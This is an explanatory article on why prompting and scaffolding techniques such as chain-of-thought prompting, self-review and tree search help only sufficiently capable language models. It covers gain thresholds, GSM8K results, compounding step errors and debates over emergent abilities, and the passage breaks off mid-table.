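# Prompting and scaffolding techniques that help only sufficiently capable models

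## What elicitation techniques are and how a threshold is measured

An elicitation technique improves a language model's performance without changing the model itself. Examples include asking the model to reason in steps, asking it to check its own answer, and having a program explore several partial solutions and keep the best. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed a somewhat wider class of methods, some of which involve extra training, and remarked that these methods often start to work only once a model is large enough.

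When a technique fails to improve a weak model's performance, it is unclear how much scaffolding in general can add to a fixed model. Scaffolding may only bring out competence the model already has. Or some scaffolding may supply competence the model lacks, and the failures may be specific to particular techniques.

### Models, prompts and scaffolds

A language model takes in text and produces a continuation, a small piece at a time. It does this with a neural network, which consists of many simple calculating units joined by connections of varying strength. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes training as the repeated adjustment of those strengths whenever the model makes mistakes. The strengths are called weights, and they make up nearly all of the model's parameters. "7B" after a model's name means it has seven billion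 parameters. Training compute is the total arithmetic used in training, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs). A developer can increase it by making the network bigger or by training on more text, so a model with more training compute does not always have more parameters.

A prompt is the text given to a model, and it may contain worked examples. Wei and Tay (2022), in *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models*, illustrate this with film reviews. Their prompt contains one review labeled positive or negative, followed by a new review, and the model continues the text with a label. Researchers call this few-shot prompting. The model's weights don't change, and the example only sets a pattern for the continuation.

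A scaffold is the prompts, program code, tools and checks around a model. Many 2026 papers call this a "harness" instead, and usage has not settled. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from a company that hosts open models, uses "scaffolding" only for the instructions and tool descriptions the model works from, and "harness" for the loop that calls the model and carries out its requests. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the developer of the Claude models, treats the two words as synonyms. It also notes that a test of an agent (a model set up to act over many steps) measures the model and the scaffold together.

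### One task, four ways

Suppose someone asks a model for the latest time to switch on the oven for dinner. The oven takes 20 minutes to heat and holds one dish at a time. A roast needs 80 minutes in the oven and 15 minutes' rest before it is served at 7:00. A tart needs 40 minutes in the oven and must be served at 7:45. The answer is 5:05.

With plain prompting, the model replies with a time straight away, so any working has to happen inside the network before the answer appears. A likely wrong reply is 5:20, which leaves out the rest.

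Chain-of-thought prompting adds a request to reason step by step, or a worked example that shows its steps. Asked when to turn on the oven for a roast that should come out at 6:45, the model might write that the roast takes 80 minutes, so it goes in at 5:25, and that the oven takes 20 minutes to heat, so it goes on at 5:05. The model uses each step it writes to produce the next, which turns a hard problem into several easy ones. However, a mistake in one step can make the final answer wrong even if the other steps are correct. If the model subtracts an hour instead of 80 minutes, it puts the roast in at 5:45 and answers 5:25.

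In self-review, or intrinsic self-correction, a second prompt shows the model its own answer and asks it to find mistakes, without adding any new information. If the first answer was 5:20, which leaves out the roast's 15-minute rest, the model may correct the omission. But if the first answer was 5:05, which is right, the model may reason that a resting roast needs no oven, drop the 15 minutes, and change its answer to 5:20.

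Search needs a program as well as prompts. In one version, tree of thoughts, the program asks the model for several possible first moves (roast first, tart first), has the model rate them, and continues from the most promising, but can go back. Cooking the tart first means switching the oven on at 4:25. Cooking the roast first lets the tart go in at 6:45 and come out at 7:25, and the oven can wait until 5:05. The program finds the later time only if the model rates "roast first" highly enough for the program to pursue it. Davidson and colleagues estimate that tree of thoughts costs about 100 times as much to run as a plain answer, compared with ten times for chain-of-thought prompting.

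In *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) group worked examples, chains of thought and tree search together as ways to bring out capabilities a model already has. They say that prompting alone cannot supply missing knowledge. If the question had left out the roasting time, a model without a usable figure for it would get little help from writing in steps.

### Gain as a function of the model

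Whether a technique works is a matter of comparing two scores for the same model on the same tasks. Let $A_0(M)$ be the baseline accuracy of model $M$, the share of tasks it gets right without the technique, and $A_T(M)$ its accuracy with technique $T$. The gain, in percentage points, is

$$G_T(M) = A_T(M) - A_0(M).$$

Keep the technique and the tasks fixed, change the model, and the gain changes, sometimes in sign.

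The gain from a technique is the share of answers it corrects minus the share it makes wrong, so a technique can change many answers and still show no gain. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), stronger models built scaffolds for weaker ones. The best scaffold for GPT-5.4-mini fixed 1,717 of its errors on 3,900 questions and made 105 correct answers wrong, for a gain of (1,717 − 105)/3,900, or about 41 percentage points.

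A stronger model does not always gain more from a scaffold. In *LongHarness Bench* (2026), a test of reasoning over long inputs, the coding scaffold OpenCode raised Qwen3.8-27B's score from 0% to 38.5%. It lowered the score of the much stronger GPT-5.6-sol from 60% to 40.5%. A simpler scaffold, mini-swe-agent, raised GPT-5.6-sol's score to 68%.

Davidson and colleagues use a different unit, the compute-equivalent gain, which allows comparison across different benchmarks. If a model was trained with compute $C$, and matching its improved score without the technique would take training compute $C'$, the gain is $C'/C$. For chain-of-thought prompting, the gain was above 9 on many benchmarks. But they calculated each gain at the model size used in the paper that introduced the technique, and they left open how the gain changes with training compute, which is what someone looking for a threshold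 needs to know.

Small gains should also be checked against the number of tasks they represent. In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran ten models in OpenCode and in mini-SWE-agent, a baseline that offers little more than a command line. On 300 software repairs from the SWE-bench Pro benchmark, OpenCode's advantage shrank from 6 points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.67 with the strongest, a decline of ten tasks. The strongest DeepSeek model scored 34.3% with OpenCode and 33.7% with mini-SWE-agent, a difference of two tasks. Anthropic advises running several trials per task because an agent that succeeds once may fail the next time, and this is especially important when differences are so small.

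### Three patterns that share a name

A threshold is the level of a stated quantity above which a technique's gain becomes positive. "It only works for large models" can describe three different patterns of gain across models. In an invented example, three models called Small, Medium and Large have baseline accuracies of 12%, 32% and 56%, and three techniques each raise Large's accuracy to 70%.

One technique does harm below the threshold:

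| Model | Baseline | With technique | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 12% | 7% | −5 |
| Medium | 32% | 35% | +3 |
| Large | 56% | 70% | +14 |

The threshold lies somewhere between Small and Medium, and anyone using Small should leave the technique alone.

Another has no effect below the threshold:

| Model | Baseline | With technique | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 12% | 12% | 0 |
| Medium | 32% | 32% | 0 |
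| Large | 56% | 70% | +14 |

Here the threshold is between Medium and Large, and the users of the weaker models lose only the cost of the extra text.

The last one helps everybody, in growing amounts:

| Model | Baseline | With technique | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 12% | 15% | +3 |
| Medium | 32% | 40% | +8 |
| Large | 56% | 70% | +14 |

Strictly, this technique has no threshold in the tested range. Each model gets a quarter more answers right with it than without it, so the gain in points grows only because the baseline does. This is the pattern we would expect if the technique multiplied a model's existing competence rather than substituting for it. An experiment on Large alone could not distinguish the three techniques. Wei and Tay call a prompting strategy "emergent" if it fails for small models and works only for sufficiently large ones, by analogy with abilities that appear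 only at scale. The term fits the technique that harms small models and the one that has no effect on them, but not the one whose gain grows with the baseline.

These shapes are harder to see in real measurements because scores cannot fall below 0% or rise above 100%. A model with a baseline of 2% can lose at most two points, so a harmful technique looks useless on it. A model with a baseline of 95% can gain at most five points, however good the technique is. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran into this problem in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The best scaffolds raised average success on SWE-bench, a set of real software issues, by almost 40% in late 2024, but the advantage later narrowed. The institute could not determine whether scaffolds were becoming less effective, the benchmark was running out of hard tasks, or scaffold builders had yet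 to catch up with newer models.

Researchers also test few model sizes. As *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) points out, many results for Google's PaLM come from versions with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. If a technique fails at 62 billion and works at 540 billion, the threshold could be anywhere in that nearly ninefold range.

Some results fit none of the tables. On the software repair tasks, Hu and colleagues found that OpenCode helped DeepSeek-R1, the weakest of their DeepSeek models, only a little, helped the intermediate ones more, and hardly helped the strongest. They suggest a threshold effect in which a model can be either too weak to exploit a complex scaffold or strong enough to do without it.

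### GSM8K, the recurring benchmark

Much of the early evidence comes from GSM8K, a collection of 8,500 grade-school word problems, about 1,000 of them for testing. For *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues had people write problems that each take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic and that a bright middle school student could solve. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) uses one of them as its example. Natalia sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the problem is to find how many she sold in all. Half of 48 is 24, so the total is 72. Answers are scored only on the final number.

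These questions were hard for models in 2021. Cobbe and colleagues extrapolated from their largest models, which had 175 billion parameters, to a naive estimate that 80% accuracy would require $10^{16}$ parameters. Writing out the steps already helped. A model with 6 billion parameters scored 20.6% when trained on full solutions and 5.2% when trained to give only the answer. By 2024, scores varied widely between models. *GSM-Plus* (2024) lists 39.58% for Mistral-7B, 73.62% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 93.25% for GPT-4, with human annotators at 96.77% on a sample. This range is useful for studying thresholds because weak and strong models can be compared on the same questions, and the answers can be marked without dispute.

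GSM8K is now easy for leading models. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) found that these models scored about 95% by January 2025, and judged about 5% of the questions faulty. Such a benchmark is usually called "saturated", which Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, define as having top models that score near the ceiling and no longer differ by more than statistical noise. MATH-500, a harder set, is becoming saturated too. According to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 report no score on it.

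The baseline has also shifted. Vendrow and colleagues asked ordinary models to think step by step, but not "reasoning" models, which are already trained to do so. With a plain prompt, a reasoning model already does much of what chain-of-thought prompting used to add, so a near-zero gain from adding it does not mean that step-by-step reasoning is useless.

### What "weak" can mean

Researchers have measured thresholds on several scales. Parameter count is the easiest to look up, but it is a poor guide across model families. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) reports that PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion hardly did. PaLM 62B had also used less training compute, so neither measure would have predicted its advantage, which likely came from better training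 data and a different architecture. *TinyGSM* (2023) reports that a system built on a model with 1.3 billion parameters reached 81.5% on GSM8K after specialised training on synthetic problems. The model was more than seven million times smaller than the extrapolation of two years before.

Baseline accuracy avoids this problem because it measures what the model can do on the tasks in question, but it can bias the comparison. Gain is calculated by subtracting baseline accuracy, so a model that scores low by chance on the baseline run will seem to gain more from the technique. A table of gains against baselines therefore tends to show larger gains for weak models, even if the technique helps all models equally. Chance cannot explain a rise from 0% to 38.5%, but it could explain a few percentage points.

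"Weak" can also mean falling short in one particular ability. A model might do clock arithmetic correctly but wrongly rate "tart first" above "roast first", and then search would fail where step-by-step prompting succeeds. The threshold also depends on the task. Hu and colleagues ranked their models by a published index of coding ability, then used that ranking to compare the same two scaffolds on other kinds of work. On GitTaskBench, where the model must use an existing code repository for a practical goal, OpenCode began to help at DeepSeek-V3.1, in the middle of the DeepSeek range. On ProgramBench, which requires writing a whole program from scratch, only the newest models, such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, benefited consistently.

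## Why chain-of-thought prompting made small models worse

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced the technique, tested it on models with 350 million to 540 billion parameters, and concluded that it helps only from around 100 billion parameters up. Smaller models reportedly produced "fluent but illogical" chains and scored lower than when they answered directly. The paper's figures show that some small models did get worse, but they put the threshold below 100 billion parameters in at least two model families. They also suggest that unreadable answers, as well as bad reasoning, lowered some scores.

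### Eight worked examples

The experiment compares two few-shot prompts that contain the same eight word problems and answers. In one problem, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and together they eat 35. The standard prompt gives only the answer, 39. The chain-of-thought prompt also shows the steps, 32 + 42 = 74 and 74 − 35 = 39. Wei and colleagues wrote the eight examples by hand and used them for every arithmetic test except AQuA. For AQuA, a multiple-choice algebra test, they took four examples from its training set.

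They ran both prompts on five model families: Google's LaMDA, PaLM and UL2, and OpenAI's GPT-3 and Codex (a model for writing program code). The GPT sizes are Wei and colleagues' best guess. These are some of the results on GSM8K:

| Model | Standard | Chain of thought | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA 420M | 2.6% | 0.4% | −2.2 |
| LaMDA 8B | 3.2% | 1.6% | −1.6 |
| LaMDA 137B | 6.5% | 14.3% | +7.8 |
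| GPT 350M | 2.2% | 0.5% | −1.7 |
| GPT 6.7B | 4.0% | 2.4% | −1.6 |
| GPT 175B | 15.6% | 46.9% | +31.3 |
| PaLM 8B | 4.9% | 4.1% | −0.8 |
| PaLM 62B | 9.6% | 29.9% | +20.3 |
| PaLM 540B | 17.9% | 56.9% | +39.0 |

PaLM 540B scored 56.9% with eight examples in its prompt, slightly above the previous best of 55%. That earlier result came from a GPT-3 model with extra training on the benchmark and a verifier to choose among its answers.

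### What the steps add

A model that writes steps before its answer also writes down an equation, does more computation before it commits itself, and fills its context with text that may bring up relevant knowledge. Any of these could be the real source of the gain. Wei and colleagues tried to separate them with three altered prompts, or ablations. LaMDA 137B scored as follows on GSM8K and on MAWPS, a collection of easier word problems:

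| What the examples show | GSM8K | MAWPS |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.5% | 43.2% |
| Equation, then answer | 5.4% | 50.1% |
| Row of dots, then answer | 6.4% | 41.3% |
| Answer, then steps | 6.1% | 43.6% |
| Steps, then answer | 14.3% | 57.9% |

The equation-only prompt tests whether the chain of thought helps only by leading the model to the right equation. On MAWPS, the equation alone gave about half the gain, but on GSM8K it gave none, so the steps in words must help in some other way there. In one GSM8K problem, Mike scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes of a ping-pong session and 25% more in the next 20. With the equation-only prompt, LaMDA 137B wrote 4 + 20 × 0.25 = 6, which adds a quarter of the minutes instead of a quarter more points. It also miscalculated the expression, which equals 9 and happens to match the correct answer. With the chain-of-thought prompt, the model first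 worked out that Mike scored 5 points in the second 20 minutes, then added the first 4.

The dots test whether extra computation alone improves accuracy. A model does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each piece of text it reads or writes, so a row of dots as long as the equation gives it more computation without any content, but accuracy did not improve. The prompt that puts the steps after the answer tests whether reasoning in the examples helps merely by bringing up useful knowledge. If so, putting the answer first would hardly matter, but the gain disappeared.

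Later work weakens the conclusion drawn from the dots, since it suggests that extra computation may help a weak model after all. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) confirms that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from filler text on common benchmarks, but it also shows that models can learn to use filler on some problems with the right training. Jang, Yang and Augenstein (2025), in *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time*, found gains without any such training. They inserted spaces, dots or dashes before the point where the model answers, and their smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, gained most, up to 12.4 points on multiple-choice questions. That figure is the best result from six kinds of filler at many lengths, so it probably overstates the gain from a kind and length chosen in advance.

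*Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) reports that worked examples with illogical reasoning helped almost as much as valid ones on a set of hard BIG-Bench tasks. If so, the examples mostly get the model to write steps, and the quality of those steps depends on what the model can already do. Wei and colleagues ran their ablations only on large models, which gained from the technique, so explaining why small models got worse requires examining the steps they wrote.

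### Mistakes in the chains

Wei and colleagues read 50 of LaMDA 137B's correct GSM8K answers and 50 of its wrong ones. The chains of thought behind the correct answers were sound, except for one or two (the main text and appendix differ on the number) that reached the right answer by luck.

Of the 50 wrong chains, 46% were almost right. In 8%, the only fault was a miscalculation, which an external calculator could repair. In another 16%, the model put a wrong number into an otherwise sound chain. For instance, it calculated a coach's yearly hours as 15 × 30, using the $30 hourly pay instead of the 50 weeks. In 22%, it left out one step. Asked for the total number of instructions in two recipes, one with 20 and the other with twice as many, it found that the longer recipe has 40 and gave 40 as the total. The remaining 54% needed substantial rewriting. In almost all of these, the model had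 misunderstood the question, and in eight of them some statements did not follow from earlier ones.

A similar reading of 45 errors that PaLM 62B made found 20 misunderstandings, 18 missing steps and seven other errors. PaLM 540B correctly answered a substantial share of the problems in each group. In one problem, Tracy cuts a 4-foot wire into 6-inch pieces, and the model has to work out how many pieces she gets. PaLM 62B multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24, while PaLM 540B converted the 4 feet to 48 inches, divided by 6 and got 8.

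LaMDA 137B and PaLM 62B both did better on GSM8K with chain-of-thought prompting. For the models whose scores fell, Wei and colleagues offer only general observations. Small models are bad at simple arithmetic, and they often never reached a final answer because they repeated themselves or their reasoning led nowhere. They also failed to apply a demonstrated pattern to new symbols. One test asks for the last letters of a person's first and last names ("Amy Brown" gives "yn"). Even with examples showing exactly how to do this, LaMDA 8B got just over 10% of the names right, compared with about half for LaMDA 68B and 77.5% for LaMDA 137B.

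### How errors compound

A simple model shows how somewhat unreliable steps can make a chain worse than a direct answer. Suppose a problem takes $k$ steps, the model gets each step right with probability $s$, and the answer is right only if every step is. Then the chain succeeds with probability $s^k$. If the model's direct accuracy is $a$, writing out the steps pays only when

$$s^k > a, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad s > a^{1/k}.$$

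For a four-step problem that a model answers directly with 15% accuracy, chain-of-thought breaks even at a per-step accuracy of $s \approx 0.62$. A model that gets 60% of its steps right completes 13% of its chains correctly, so writing out the steps lowers its accuracy by two percentage points, while one that gets 90% right completes 66% and gains 51 points. With eight steps, the break-even accuracy per step rises to 0.79.

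Accuracy on the whole problem also rises increasingly steeply as the steps improve. As $s$ goes from 0.5 to 0.9 in increments of 0.1, the share of correct four-step chains goes from 6% to 13%, 24%, 41% and 66%. So a model family whose single steps improve smoothly with size can seem to acquire reasoning suddenly. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) solve the formula for the longest chain that a model completes half the time, which is $\ln 0.5 / \ln s$. This is between six and seven steps at $s = 0.9$ and about 69 at $s = 0.99$.

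Wei and colleagues' results allow a rough check of the formula, because one part of MAWPS consists of one-step problems, and accuracy on these is an estimate of $s$. With chain-of-thought prompting, PaLM 8B got 46.6% of them right, PaLM 62B 85.6% and PaLM 540B 94.1%. Raising these to the fourth power gives 5%, 54% and 78%, while the actual GSM8K scores were 4.1%, 29.9% and 56.9%. The formula is about right for the smallest model and too optimistic for the larger ones, perhaps because a step in a GSM8K problem is harder than a one-step problem, or because many GSM8K problems take more than four steps. For PaLM 8B, whose direct accuracy on GSM8K was 4.9%, the formula gives a break-even $s$ of 0.47, almost exactly its one-step accuracy, which is consistent with its loss of only 0.8 percentage points.

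Direct answers also get worse as problems get longer, and for strong models this matters more. With standard prompting, PaLM 540B solved 94.1% of the one-step problems but only 42.2% of those in MultiArith, the part of MAWPS whose problems take several operations. With chain-of-thought prompting it solved 94.1% and 94.7%, so the technique stopped the decline on longer problems without improving accuracy on short ones. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) found the same pattern in three newer models. Their direct accuracy fell steadily as problems needed more consecutive steps, while their accuracy with chain-of-thought prompting hardly changed.

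The formula assumes that steps fail independently, every step is equally hard, and the model never recovers from a mistake. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) derives the same law from the same assumptions, but real chains depart from them.

Errors at different steps are clearly not independent. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports that models made an error in 3.1% of steps that followed a correct step and in 8.9% of steps that followed an error. The formula is still usable if one error is enough to ruin the answer, because later errors then make no difference, but it should use the accuracy of a step when every earlier step is correct. Average accuracy over all steps is lower, because errors cluster in chains that have already failed, and using it would make chains look worse than they are.

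The assumption that steps are equally hard is a bigger problem. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each and had them keep a running total as new words came in. Most models were nearly perfect on the first word, but even the best one in that experiment, Qwen3-32B, was right in fewer than half of its runs after 15 words. At a constant 99% accuracy per step, it would have stayed above half for about 69 steps. Its accuracy per step fell as the task went on, partly because earlier mistakes in its context made new ones more likely. Earlier mistakes did not have this effect on reasoning models.

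For small models on GSM8K, the first step seems to be the hardest. In *First-Step Advantage*, Jain, Miller and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write the first step of each solution and let a small model finish. OLMo-7B's score rose from 13.6% to 37.9%, and LLaMA2-7B's from 10.5% to 23.3%. If every problem had four equally hard steps, OLMo-7B would get each step right 61% of the time, and supplying the first step would raise its score only to about 22%. The actual rise implies that the model got the first step right only 36% of the time, and each later step over 70% of the time. A good first step also determines the approach to the problem, so some of its value may have little to do with calculation.

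Wei and colleagues' reading of LaMDA 137B's chains supports the assumption that models do not often recover from mistakes in their reasoning, at least for that model. Only one or two of the 50 correct answers they read followed a faulty chain, and there should have been more if the model had often recovered.

### How much harm there was

On GSM8K, small models lost about one to two points from scores that were already close to zero. PaLM 8B's loss is about 11 problems out of 1,319, which could easily be chance. GPT 350M fell from about 29 correct answers to seven, which is harder to attribute to chance but would matter little to anyone using the model. These losses also come from a single set of examples. When the worked steps were written by other people, or written more concisely, LaMDA 137B's GSM8K score varied between 11.1% and 17.6%.

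The best evidence that chain-of-thought prompting did real harm comes from GPT 6.7B on easier problems, where accuracy had more room to fall. On ASDiv, a set of 2,096 word problems, its accuracy fell from 8.6% to 3.6%, or about 105 fewer correct answers. On the one-step problems in MAWPS, it fell from 13.5% to 3.9%. Errors compounding across steps can't explain the loss on one-step problems. Perhaps the model copied the format of the examples and added steps the problem didn't need, or never reached an answer.

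The biggest drops are on tests with a fixed set of answers:

| Model and test | Standard | Chain of thought | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA 420M, AQuA | 23.5% | 8.3% | 20% |
| GPT 350M, StrategyQA | 20.6% | 0.9% | 50% |

StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a pear would sink in water. A model that always finished with a clear "yes" or "no" should get about half of them right, however poor its reasoning. GPT 350M scored 0.9%. It is much more likely that most of its chains ended without a readable answer than that it answered almost every question wrong. If half of the readable answers were right, less than 2% of its chains had one. The same calculation for LaMDA 420M on AQuA gives about 40% of chains with a readable answer.

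The idea that unreadable answers lowered the small models' scores is an inference from the scores, because Wei and colleagues did not publish a count of such answers. It does agree with their remark that small models often failed to produce a readable answer. The small models may also have reasoned badly, since a chain that goes in circles is both illogical and unreadable. Standard prompting has the same problem. GPT 350M's 20.6% with standard prompting is already far below what guessing would score, and on a yes-or-no test about sports, GPT 1.3B scored 0% with standard prompting and 26.9% with chains. Some apparent gains from chains are therefore probably due to format too.

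More recent experiments show how easily scoring can create an apparent loss. Vaddi (2026), in *Can Small Models Reason About Legal Documents?*, found that asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the average accuracy of nine models on a five-option legal test from 53.7% to 37.7%. Vaddi's scoring program marked an answer wrong if it found no valid option, and when it found several it could take the first, so a response that discussed option A before choosing C might be scored as A. Kurtulush corrected two scoring errors in an earlier version of his study, and with the corrected scores none of the three models lost accuracy on either of two multiple-choice tests. On program-writing problems, however, Qwen-2.5-7B still fell from 74.4% to 45.7% after the correction.

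Worked examples can also hurt performance directly, and not just in weak models. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) reports that worked examples from the benchmark significantly lower the scores of reasoning models. It explains that matching the examples' style and format distracts from the problem, without enough benefit to make up for it when the model doesn't need the guidance. A weak model may be hurt in a similar way because it can't use the guidance. A better prompt or scoring program can recover a correct answer given in the wrong format, but it can't repair a chain of thought that never contained a correct answer.

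### The figure of 100 billion parameters

The 100-billion-parameter threshold is imprecise. Wei and colleagues write in their main text that gains appear only at about that size, but in their appendix they write that chain-of-thought prompting harmed most models below 10 billion. They tested three models of known size between 10 and 100 billion parameters, and all three improved on GSM8K. UL2 20B gained only 0.3 points and LaMDA 68B 2.5 points, but PaLM 62B tripled its score. On that benchmark, losses turned into gains somewhere between 8 and 62 billion parameters for PaLM and between 8 and 68 billion for LaMDA. For GPT the range is 6.7 to 175 billion, which is too wide to be very informative.

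Some gains appeared at 8 billion parameters. PaLM 8B's score fell slightly on GSM8K, but it rose from 26.2% to 30.5% on MAWPS and from 55.1% to 75.2% on the sports questions. Wei and colleagues describe the copying test as possible only at 100 billion parameters, but PaLM 62B went from 6.8% to over 85% on two-word names.

Chain-of-thought prompting also lowered some larger models' scores. PaLM 62B lost 1.5 points on SVAMP, another set of word problems, and LaMDA 137B fell from 25.5% to 20.6% on AQuA. The AQuA drop may be noise, because the test had only 254 questions and both scores were near chance. GPT 175B's drop from 79.5% to 73.5% on a multiple-choice test of common sense is stronger evidence, because the model was clearly good at the test without chain-of-thought prompting.

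The figure applies to a few model families from 2022, and even among those tests the break-even point varied by task. It does not apply to later small models. Kurtulush found gains of 68 and 60 points on GSM8K in models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

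## Whether the chain-of-thought threshold is about size, training or measurement

In 2022, PaLM with 8 billion parameters scored slightly lower on GSM8K with chain-of-thought prompting than without it. Four years later, Kurtulush measured gains of 60 and 68 points on the same benchmark in models of about the same size, so size alone can't explain the threshold. Either the newer models' training lowered it, or it came partly from how researchers scored the answers.

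### Size and emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Accuracy stays near chance up to some critical scale and then rises well above it. The paper counts some prompting strategies as emergent too, and lists the scale at which each ability or technique emerged, including these:

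| Technique | Model | Parameters | Training FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought prompting, word problems | LaMDA | 68B | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Chain-of-thought prompting, StrategyQA | PaLM | 62B | 2.9 × 10²³ |
| Asking for steps without worked examples | GPT-3 | 175B | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Scratchpad, 8-digit addition | LaMDA | 40M | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ |

A scratchpad also consists of written intermediate steps, but researchers trained the models to write them. With that training, writing steps improved addition in a model 1,700 times smaller than the one that first gained from chain-of-thought prompting on word problems. Addition is a narrower task, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but the scratchpad result already suggested that a model doesn't need tens of billions of parameters to benefit from writing steps.

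The paper doesn't claim that any particular scale is necessary. It predicts that better data and training will bring emergent abilities to smaller models, and gives instruction following as an example. Training on written instructions first seemed to help only models with at least 68 billion parameters, but other researchers soon got similar behavior from an 11-billion-parameter model with a different architecture.

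In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested whether size matters once models have learned equally well. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same text and compared them by pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token (a small piece of text). Models with the same loss performed about equally, whatever their size. On GSM8K, with worked steps in the prompt, all three sizes did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved gradually.

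A small model needs more text to reach the same loss. The 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained on 3 trillion tokens, while a separate set of models with up to 6 billion parameters, trained on at most 500 billion tokens, stayed close to chance on GSM8K. The loss figure of 2.2 holds only for this text and tokenizer. Du and colleagues reported no direct-answer baseline for GSM8K, so their result locates the point where accuracy with chain-of-thought prompting starts to rise, which may differ from the point where it starts to beat direct answering.

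### Sudden rises and all-or-nothing scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that many sudden jumps come from the choice of metric. Suppose the probability $p$ that a model gets a single token right rises smoothly with its number of parameters $N$, for instance as

$$p = \exp\left(-(N/c)^{\alpha}\right), \quad \alpha < 0.$$

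If an answer has $L$ tokens and counts only when all of them are right, accuracy is roughly $p^L$. This is the formula for compounding reasoning steps, applied to the pieces of an answer. For a five-token answer it gives:

| Probability per token | Expected wrong tokens | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.0 | 8% |
| 0.7 | 1.5 | 17% |
| 0.8 | 1.0 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 59% |

The number of wrong tokens falls by the same amount in each row, while the share of correct answers rises by 9, then 16, then 26 points.

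Schaeffer and colleagues tested the measurement explanation on GPT-3 models doing two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy jumped at the largest sizes, but when they scored the same outputs by the number of wrong tokens, the improvement was smooth. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench appeared under two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grading, neither of which gives credit for a near miss. They conclude that some reported cases of emergence are artifacts of measurement, but they don't rule out emergence altogether.

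Researchers still dispute how much of the suddenness this explains. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* had already called the objection incomplete because it doesn't explain why the intermediate steps themselves get better. Du and colleagues rescored two multiple-choice exams with continuous measures, such as the probability the model gave to the correct option, and the threshold remained. The 2025 survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, however, describes an analysis of 1,186 public models on six benchmarks, including GSM8K, and 4,569 models on six harder ones. None of the twelve benchmarks showed a sharp transition. But those models came from many developers, and differences in training could blur a jump that is sharp within one model family.

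The measurement argument can explain a steep rise with chain-of-thought prompting, such as PaLM's on GSM8K, but it cannot by itself explain why steps would lower a score. GPT 6.7B did worse with steps than without them, even though both sets of answers were scored by the same all-or-nothing rule. Rescaling two scores changes the gap between them but not which is higher. It can change which of two averages over many questions is higher, but only if the steps helped on some questions and hurt on others, and the harm would still need an explanation.

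When a scoring program fails to detect a model's answers, a small loss can look large. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* reports that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 88.6% on GSM8K when given only the problem. With one worked example in the prompt, it scored 3.0% when a program looked for the benchmark's own answer marker, and 86.9% when a further prompt asked the model to state its final number. The loss was about 86 points by the first method and 2 by the second. With 16 examples, the score by the first method rose to 81.1%, presumably because the model had picked up the format.

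### Training models to reason in steps

Developers now teach models to reason in two main ways. In distillation, a strong model writes out solutions and a smaller model trains on them. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and training makes it more likely to repeat the kinds of attempts that reached a correct answer. Both methods change the model's weights, so neither is an elicitation technique.

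Training can raise scores far more than a prompt does. Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, tested models on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and told all of them to think step by step. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 13.3%, and adding "Wait" twice to make it keep reasoning raised its score only to 15.6%. A model of the same size, distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, scored 77.8%.

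Reinforcement learning also works on smaller models, but what it teaches can be narrow. Javanmard, Mirzasoleiman and Mirrokni (2025), in *Understanding the Role of Training Data in Test-Time Scaling*, took Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and trained one copy on greatest-common-divisor problems and another on finding the roots of polynomials. They chose the two tasks because training on one doesn't help with the other. Then they tested all three models on greatest common divisors:

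| Model | Shorter chains | Longer chains | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 30.4% | 27.2% | 28% |
| Trained on divisors | 75.0% | 38.4% | 44% |
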